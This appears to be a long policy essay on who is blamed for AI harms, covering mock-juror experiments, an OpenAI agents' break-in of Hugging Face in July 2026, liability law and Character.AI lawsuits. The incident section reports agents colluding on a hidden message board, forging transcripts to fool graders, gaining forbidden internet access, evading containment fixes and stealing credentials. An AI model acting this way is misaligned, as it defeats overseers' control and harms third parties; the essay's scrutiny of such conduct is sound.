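Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the theft in both versions. When the AI chose the method, they blamed the developer significantly more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado state the reverse at one point in their discussion, but their tables show more blame for the developer. Participants also thought the theft fairly likely to have happened without Brown (57 out of 100), but much less likely without the developer (28).

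When the scenario included the developer, Brown's causality rating fell from 51 to 38 and his blame rating from 50 to 36, even though this version added that Brown had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings fell too little to distinguish the change from chance. Participants therefore had not been blaming the AI as a stand-in for its developer. They blamed both the AI and the developer heavily, which they could do because the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

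These results count against a simple version of the accountability claim. Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is answerable for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. Carro and Lagnado's participants accepted that the AI had acted autonomously and still held its developer responsible. But the participants had read that the developer failed to test properly, and a developer that had tested carefully might have received much lower ratings.

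The comparison with the earlier study also has weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups separately, with average ages of about 38 and 46, rather than randomly assigning people to read the story with or without the developer. The drops in Brown's ratings for causality and blame were only narrowly statistically significant.

Participants blamed the developer that knew of the danger about as much as the one that had not looked for it, although Critch and Russell's classification would probably count only the first as "wilful indifference". Knowledge did affect one rating, foreseeability, which was 81 for the developer that knew and 62 for the other. If people judge real companies the same way, a company would not escape blame by skipping tests that could reveal a danger. However, the two stories also differed in what Brown did, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the developer's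 knowledge.

The fifth study again left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, this extra detail cut Brown's causality rating from 51 to 25 and his blame from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado had concluded from the developer study that adding a human changes only how people judge the other humans. The fifth study suggests that people simply blame the user less whenever a story has more parties in it, human or not. The result is also a problem for critics who want more accurate descriptions of AI systems, because describing how the system worked made its user seem less responsible. The effect appeared only when Brown had made a harmless request. When he ordered the crime, participants blamed him heavily whether the story presented the AI as one system (87) or as two parts (93).

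### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

A jury that divides fault must assign 100 percent in total, and it cannot assign any to an AI system, which is not a legal person and has no money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *No One to Blame*, studied what happens to the share of fault that people would otherwise assign to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific to act as mock jurors and preregistered their hypotheses.

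They first taught the jurors when conduct counts as legal fault. A reasonably careful person would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and such harm was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of his recordings to fake her kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan from a friend, who had also advised him to fast.
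- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.
- An AI system deleted an electronics shop's records while trying to speed up a restaurant's website on the same server.

The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. They then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

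Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Counting each verdict separately, jurors assigned the AI some fault in 97 of 389, or about a quarter. They did so in 40 percent of verdicts on the novel and 37 percent on the deleted records, but in only 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the diet. The researchers had written the first two cases, but not the others, so that the company helped cause the harm. Jurors therefore blamed the AI mainly when its maker was also involved.

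The jurors differed in how closely they connected the AI with the company. One gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the records without checking with anyone, and did not want to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that a juror first gives to the AI and then moves to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. Three jurors in the novel case illustrate this. They all began by assigning 10 percent of the blame to the author, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the editor who used the AI, and 15 percent to the AI.

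The first juror added the AI's 15 percent of the fault to the deployer's 40, leaving the author with 10 percent, the deployer with 55 and the editor with 35. The second increased all three parties' shares in proportion, to about 12, 47 and 41 percent, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third chose 25, 30 and 45 percent, which gave the deployer less fault than it had when the AI was included.

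The money depends on the legal rules. Suppose that the author's own share reduces his compensation, and that the court applies proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share. On a loss of $100,000, the three verdicts lead to these amounts:

| New division of fault (author/deployer/editor) | Author bears | Deployer pays | Editor pays | Author receives if the editor has no money |
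|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/55/35 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| 12/47/41 | $12,000 | $47,000 | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| 25/30/45 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |

Rescaling saves the deployer $8,000 compared with paying the AI's whole share. The editor pays $6,000 of this and the author loses the other $2,000. The last column matters because the user of an AI system usually has far less money than the company that deployed it.

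### Two ways to measure leakage

Nguyen and colleagues measured leakage in two ways, which give very different results. The absolute measure adds up any changes in the victim's and user's shares, on the assumption that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault. In the example, the second juror leaked 2 points to the author and 6 to the editor, for a total of 8, and the third leaked 25. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts in which jurors had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

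The proportional measure compares the new shares with rescaled ones. By this measure, the second juror leaked nothing, while the third leaked about 13 points to the author and 4 to the editor. Blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent. The researchers left out two verdicts that had given the AI all of the fault, since there was nothing to rescale. Under both measures, they ignored very small changes.

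Whether 73 or 27 percent is the better figure depends on what the company owes. There is a good legal argument that it should be liable for the AI's share, because employers are generally liable for the fault of their employees. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64 percent. A company that replaces an employee with an AI agent would gain an odd advantage if it were no longer liable for fault in the same work.

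But the accountability claim is about whether people excuse the company, and a juror who rescales has not excused it, because that juror still holds the deployer more at fault than the editor, in the same proportion as before. American courts also usually rescale the shares when one of the parties at fault cannot pay. The 27 percent is therefore the better measure of a tendency to excuse companies, and it amounts to less than 7 percent of all 389 verdicts. By the proportional measure, some jurors moved fault towards the company, including the first juror in the example. Another, in the diet case, reasoned that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "then its creator should bear the burden".

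Even this smaller figure may not describe what happens in court. Every mock juror first divided fault among four parties, including the AI, and then had to take back the AI's share, whereas real jurors never see the AI on the list. To test whether an unspoken wish to blame the AI costs victims money, the study would have needed another group that divided fault among only the other three parties from the start.

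Older research may help explain why blame would shift to victims and users. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of people who said they had been injured. That suspicion could help explain why some blame moves to victims. Users may serve as what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

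Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who negligently deploy or use generative AI. This would let a victim collect the full award from any defendant at fault, so the author in the second verdict could recover $88,000 from the deployer even if the editor had no money. The rule would not help with blame that shifted to the victim. Legislators can also divide fault among companies, as Colorado did in 2026 for developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

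One objection to joint and several liability is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers taught some jurors a rule under which a small change in fault would greatly change who paid, then let them revise their verdicts using a calculator that showed the payments. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold at which the payments changed, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned ordinary proportional rules.

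The study also tested the idea that treating AI as a person harms accountability. At the end, jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings were at most weakly related to how much fault they had assigned to the AI. The measured correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and the true values could easily be zero. But Carro and Lagnado cite work by Minjoo Joo in which people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. The two results need not conflict, because someone may see no mind in the chatbot they use at home and still see one in an AI that deletes a shop's records.

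### Leniency towards people who delegate to machines

An older experiment, reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), tested whether people can escape blame by handing a task to a machine. The question had come up after the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, when Lufthansa's ticket prices jumped and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

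In a laboratory experiment at a German university, 149 people solved visual logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether a third person's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. For half the participants the delegate was another person in the room, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people did. The third person could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set the amounts in advance for success and failure, both with and without delegation.

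When the outcome was good, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. When it was bad, people in the group with the algorithm received an average of €0.85 if they had relied on their own answers and €1.30 if they had delegated. In the group with human helpers, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that chance could easily explain. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

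The evidence for this is thin. The 44-cent difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), and the researchers did not directly test whether it was larger than the 10-cent difference in the other group. They showed that people were more lenient towards someone who failed by using a machine than towards someone who failed alone, which is narrower than their conclusion. Participants did not seem to exploit this leniency, since 56 percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who expected to have made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which suggests that they mostly wanted the third person to get the bonus.

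The experiment does have real payments, which the two later ones lack. It is also about the person who delegates, whom the accountability claim often overlooks. That person is more like a hospital or employer that buys an AI tool than the company that built it. Carro and Lagnado similarly found that Brown received less blame when the AI chose the method, while the developer still received a great deal. These experiments suggest that if an autonomous AI shields anyone from blame, it shields its users more than its makers.

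### Changing the words instead of the facts

None of these experiments tested doomsday language. Carro and Lagnado changed what the AI, the user and the developer did, Nguyen and colleagues changed who could bear fault, and Feier and colleagues changed who solved the puzzles. The accountability claim, however, is about whether people blame a company less when they hear the same facts in different words.

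Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for a harm between the system and its creators. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) mention this experiment in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human. They also argue that ordinary grammar can encourage people to see an agent, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the software as a speaker.

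This supports the critics' view that wording matters, but mainly when the wording personifies AI. A warning can leave out the companies without presenting AI as a person, as the 22-word extinction statement does. To test external framing, researchers would have to show some participants a warning that AI could cause human extinction, then give all participants the same account of an incident, including what the developer did. They could add a third group whose warning named the companies building AI. If the first warning reduced blame for the developer and the second did not, the critics would have good evidence that the framing itself was the cause.

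Such an experiment would still need more realistic cases. The stories in the 2026 studies state as fact what the developer knew and which tests it skipped, but a real company might dispute both or keep its test results secret. Both samples came from the same website, and all the mock jurors had at least a bachelor's degree. They also decided alone, without lawyers to question the company or other jurors to argue with.

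## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI systems carried out a real break-in much like the bank theft that Carro and Lagnado had invented for their experiments. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools, could attack computer systems. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They copied private code and login credentials, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

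Carro and Lagnado could state what their developer knew, but most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from a technical report that OpenAI itself published on 26 August. The facts can be told as a story about what the agents did or as one about what OpenAI's employees did.

### The agents' story

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents. Two of the researchers work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. For much of the reading, they had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

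The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a software flaw and scores it on whether it can use that flaw to break in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they installed software from a shared server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message on that server, and others soon found it. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the rest.

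Most of this effort went into getting a passing score without solving the task. The agents wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they worked out how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their task.

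Journalists often put the agents at the centre of the story. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP article in the Straits Times, describes "two rogue OpenAI artificial intelligence models" that left their confined environment. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), in TIME, also describes a model that escaped containment. Both articles name OpenAI, but they present it as the owner of something that escaped.

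OpenAI's first statement came closer to external framing. As Common Dreams quotes it, the statement opened by saying that Hugging Face had caught "an AI agent" in its systems, which OpenAI called "something we expect to become more commonplace", as if predicting events outside its control. The company did not say that the agent was its own until the next paragraph.

### The employees' story

By OpenAI's account, agents in training began leaving one another notes on the shared server on 12 May, two months before the break-in. By 26 May they had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI's chronology lists no shutdown in response.

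On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. By then agents had administrator control of the server, and they kept it until 4 July, when their traffic made the server unavailable.

A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time OpenAI discovered how far the agents had got. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, through a rebuilt server meant to prevent this.

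OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board at the time of these repairs, or did not grasp what it meant. But the staff who answered the June alert had already identified the board, so the company had the information it needed before it restarted the tests.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion of 10–13 July while it was happening. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems started another investigation, which found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs and informed Hugging Face. It reported that the related research models had been shut down by 23 July, and it ended all training and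 use of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July, it found one more version and shut it down.

OpenAI made some of the relevant decisions before the break-in. It ran the test without the safeguards it puts on customers' models because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on coding agents inside the company. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

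Some people told the story this way before most of the dates were public. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, wrote on 30 July that OpenAI had chosen to build a system with these abilities, chosen the conditions and aims of the test, and chosen to leave the safeguards off. He called the result "a foreseeable governance failure". A September report on OpenAI's restructuring by Not For Private Gain (2026) adds another choice to this list, the decision to restart the same models after a partial repair. It also notes that state attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI on this kind of decision.

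### How well the dates hold up

Other evidence confirms only the middle of this chronology. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside the scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no fee but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. They acknowledge that some of their judgement calls took into account the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

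Independent researchers have examined what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for the decisions of 26 May, 27 June and 29 July. The dates are credible because the company had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it. It had more reason to leave things out, and it does not say who advised letting the June run continue or why they advised it.

According to a summary of Hugging Face's records on Dubach's personal website, the company traced the first action to 9 July, the entry into its main systems to 11 July and the end of the attack to 13 July, when it cut off access. OpenAI likewise reports that agents collected Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and used Hugging Face's servers against it from 11 July. The break-in itself therefore lasted from 11 to 13 July, after a day or two of preparation.

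### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that the story about the agents is wrong and also useful to OpenAI. They published the article on 3 November with a Princeton report, which analyses the incident in terms of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held to account. On this view, OpenAI resembles a factory that keeps a machine running after the alarm has gone off.

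Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should begin with what the company decided and who was responsible, rather than with why the model behaved as it did. They say a model has no intent or knowledge of its own. Everything it produces comes from human decisions, and OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that starting with the model's behavior suits the company, which wants the incident to look novel and unforeseen, and wants "Who is liable?" to look like a hard new question that only AI raises.

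The starting point could matter in negligence law, because a company is generally at fault only for harm it should have foreseen. Someone who starts with the agents will collect evidence of how strange they were, such as the message board and the forged transcripts, while someone who starts with 27 June will find an alert and a decision to carry on.

OpenAI's report gives the critics some support. It attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. People at OpenAI had a part in all three. The test's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and the 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent, and let some agents reason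 for much longer than its products allow. Its staff had known since May that agents were exchanging messages.

The critics' timeline needs two corrections. First, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, 55 days after the first signs on 26 May. The critics say OpenAI took 64 days to shut the agents down, because they count to the last shutdown on 29 July. Second, Wijk and colleagues counted the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on a later message board, which began on 8 July, but the critics list them under the June alert. The staff who let the June run continue had not seen anything on that scale. The second correction does not help OpenAI much, because the largest exchange took place after the company had found one message board and restarted the tests.

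The claim that nothing suggests these agents were uncontrollable is a more serious problem. OpenAI could and did end their runs, but when it tried to confine agents that were still running, they got around the fixes within about a day. People remained responsible for the agents even during the time they did not control them.

Writers who play down the agents' behaviour can also get the facts wrong. In July Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff blames human error and hubris. He doubts that the models went rogue, since they were pursuing the objective they had been given, and says that from their perspective they were not cheating, because they had broken no explicit rule. The transcripts contradict his claim about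 cheating, since agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and some tried to conceal how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI adds that they tried to deceive the automatic graders, but that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive people. A company that accepted Rogoff's description might conclude that it only had to add an explicit rule.

### What the training rewarded

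Developers' choices can make a system misaligned, though Nguyen and colleagues treat "misalignment" as an alternative to explanations that involve human decisions. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in its blog post and explains in its technical report how its training encouraged those actions.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement. The agent attempts a task, software scores the result, and a good score makes the agent more likely to act the same way again. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original and copied the program. The software gave the copy a good score, which also reinforced the break-in. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It gave itself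 full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. Agents had also learned to collaborate through improvised channels, and their more serious exchanges became much more frequent as training went on. The agents who set up the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and its route to the internet were open. People's failure to close them in May may therefore have helped to produce the agents' behaviour in July.

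*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. If an investigation confirmed the warning, it would be evidence of what the company knew, but investigators would struggle to assess that evidence without understanding how training affected the model.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since proposed investigations of this sort for the worst incidents, led or reviewed by outside researchers with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. METR has already collected 44 cases of agents that acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results.

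Investigators can ask both why the agents acted as they did and who is responsible, and they would miss something by asking only one. An investigator who looked only at the restart on 7 July might recommend that on-call staff report to more senior people, and never learn that the company's training had rewarded break-ins. An investigator who looked only at the training might never ask who let the June run continue. The critics' complaint does apply to the METR and Redwood investigation, which examined the agents closely and left out the managers, but OpenAI set those limits.

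### Employers, negligence and wild animals

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*. It doesn't cover AI agents, as Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no duty of care to breach and cannot be an employee. The main US law against hacking applies to those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, a requirement its drafters wrote with people in mind.

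The victim would instead have to show that OpenAI or its human staff were negligent. They would need to establish what reasonable care requires when a company trains, tests and contains a frontier model, then show that OpenAI fell short of it and that this caused the damage. The developer holds most of the evidence, and even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned. A criminal case would be even harder. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that it would require the company to have been at least reckless, and that he doubted it would succeed.

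Weil suggests strict liability, under which whoever carries out a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. American law already applies this rule to blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Porcaro (2026) separately argues for the same rule in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, saying that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

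Strict liability would make the dispute over "rogue" agents largely irrelevant in court. The owner of an escaped tiger, for example, is liable even if it acted on its own. The dispute would matter a great deal under a rule modelled on employment. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Talk of misalignment could therefore protect a developer if courts treated AI agents like employees, because the developer could argue that its agent had acquired a goal of its own in training. No such rule exists yet, and even under one, the agents' reasoning in this incident would probably count against OpenAI, because it shows them pursuing the high score that the company had set as their goal.

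Liability deters only a company that can pay. If the agents had attacked a power grid, the damage might have exceeded everything OpenAI owned. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, starting when they use a model internally, since this incident involved no product on sale. For risks too large to insure, he would have courts add punitive damages in proportion to the risk the company took. Suppose a test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion of uninsurable harm, and it actually caused $2 million of harm. The expected uninsurable harm was $50 million, so under a simple version of his proposal the court would order the developer to pay $50 million in addition to the $2 million.

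A court would struggle to estimate a probability like the 1 in 10,000, and Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about presenting personal judgements as probabilities would apply to whatever figure it chose. But under the proposal, catastrophic risk is a reason to charge the developer more, and a company that had publicly warned of disaster would find it hard to argue in such a case that the risk was zero.

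Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, when its precautions seemed to him reasonable enough to make negligence hard to prove. He argued from this that fault was the wrong test. The August report weakens his example, because a plaintiff can now point to the June alert, the advice to carry on and the restart after an incomplete repair, though other cases may lack such evidence. Calo also told AFP that now that an escape has happened, future plaintiffs will find it easier to show that a developer should have expected one.

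Strict liability also weakens accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires the actor to explain its conduct as well as face consequences. If a developer must pay however careful it was, the court has less need to find out who ignored the alert. Insurers might ask, to learn what they were covering, but their files are not public.

Any of these rules also needs someone to bring a case. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. On 31 July he called for some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but said that his company would not take legal action for the time being. Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that would make developers liable, even if they had taken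 care, when an AI does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. The bills would apply only where no user or intermediary was at fault.

### The investigations

Public authorities have begun questioning OpenAI without waiting for Hugging Face to sue. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee, opened an investigation of the company. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. Senators from both parties sent the company questions, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

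Hawley's inquiry complicates the claim that doomsday talk weakens accountability. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the senator used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case for examining decisions by OpenAI's leaders. It is unclear whether the inquiry will lead to consequences. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will take control of both chambers, and gain the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chair, and the new majority will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

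Nguyen and colleagues also list an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Reuters reported at the end of September that the inquiry covered several AI companies, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it is not purely a response to the break-in. IAPS points out that no federal law requires a developer to report incidents involving models that it uses only internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that OpenAI notified the European Union's AI regulators, but warns that similar incidents could go unreported because the European duty to report has significant limits.

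State attorneys general have been more forceful. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accuses the company of having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena and said OpenAI had "unleashed" the model. Both verbs exaggerate, because OpenAI never intended to release the model, but both describe the incident as something the company did.

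Alabama's subpoena relies on a state law against deceptive trade practices, so the state can proceed without deciding whether software can intend anything. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* reports that the subpoena makes 16 requests over 17 pages. Alabama wants information about every unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model and the names of everyone at the company who raised a safety concern. The demand for names has become more pointed since OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues, fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They also list inquiries by Montana and Florida.

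California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has followed a subpoena with a civil complaint against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco. He is seeking money and a court order against the practices he objects to. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report, says that he blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that he argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. He alleges that this conduct broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that the company misled the public about safety.

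According to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The phrase "lost control" fits an account centred on the agents, yet California uses it to accuse the company. A few days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. They asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control what they build.

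## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Public Citizen and its allies want a court to act before a catastrophe happens. Families who blame a chatbot for a death bring a more familiar kind of case, with an identified victim, a company that supplied the product and no mention of extinction. If doomsday talk lets companies avoid accountability, they should find it harder to do so in these cases.

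Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power, then licensed its model and rehired the founders. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that her lawsuit was the first in the United States against an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. She attached many of the court papers to her testimony.

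### What Garcia alleged

Garcia's complaint is mostly about design decisions. The app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and until the summer of 2024 it was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. Its characters stuttered, wrote "uhm" and showed the dots that appear when a person is typing. Many insisted they were real people, and some claimed to be licensed therapists. According to Garcia, when Sewell confided that he was having suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human, and the company had no way to alert an adult.

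Garcia's account begins at Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot called LaMDA. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleges that they founded the company to get around Google's policies. Shazeer denies this and says he saw an opportunity to show what the technology could do as entertainment.

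In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether anyone had done wrong.

The defendants first argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the claim that it was a defective product. Product liability helps families because it can be strict, so they may not have to prove carelessness. But courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. For example, they have rejected such claims over video games and Dungeons & Dragons from families who said the content had inspired violence or suicide.

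Conway avoided this problem by separating the app from what its characters said. She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, alleging that its app had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked, not any idea it expressed. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age check. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the core issue as whether the language model itself is defective, but Conway's ruling was narrower.

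For negligence, Garcia also had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but they cited no authority for this and Conway did not adopt it. She relied instead on a broader rule that people whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. She found that, on the facts alleged, releasing the app had created such a risk.

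Garcia also claimed that the defendants had failed to warn of the app's dangers, and said she would have kept Sewell off it if she had known of them. The defendants replied that she had not shown that she usually monitored his use of technology or read software warnings. This argument would have shifted the question from what the company told parents to Garcia's own conduct as a parent. Judge Conway knew of no legal authority that required Garcia to show such a history.

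Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding the company, because Google's researchers had allegedly documented the dangers of LaMDA and Google had then provided computing services tailored to the company's needs. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

### A warning that became evidence

The ruling on duty depended on what the defendants could foresee, and some of the evidence was an earlier warning about AI. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors published a paper on the dangers of large language models, which they wrote while Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. Garcia's complaint quotes the paper's argument that people readily see meaning and intention in machine-generated text. Conway cited that part of the complaint when she wrote that the defendants had allegedly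 known the risks.

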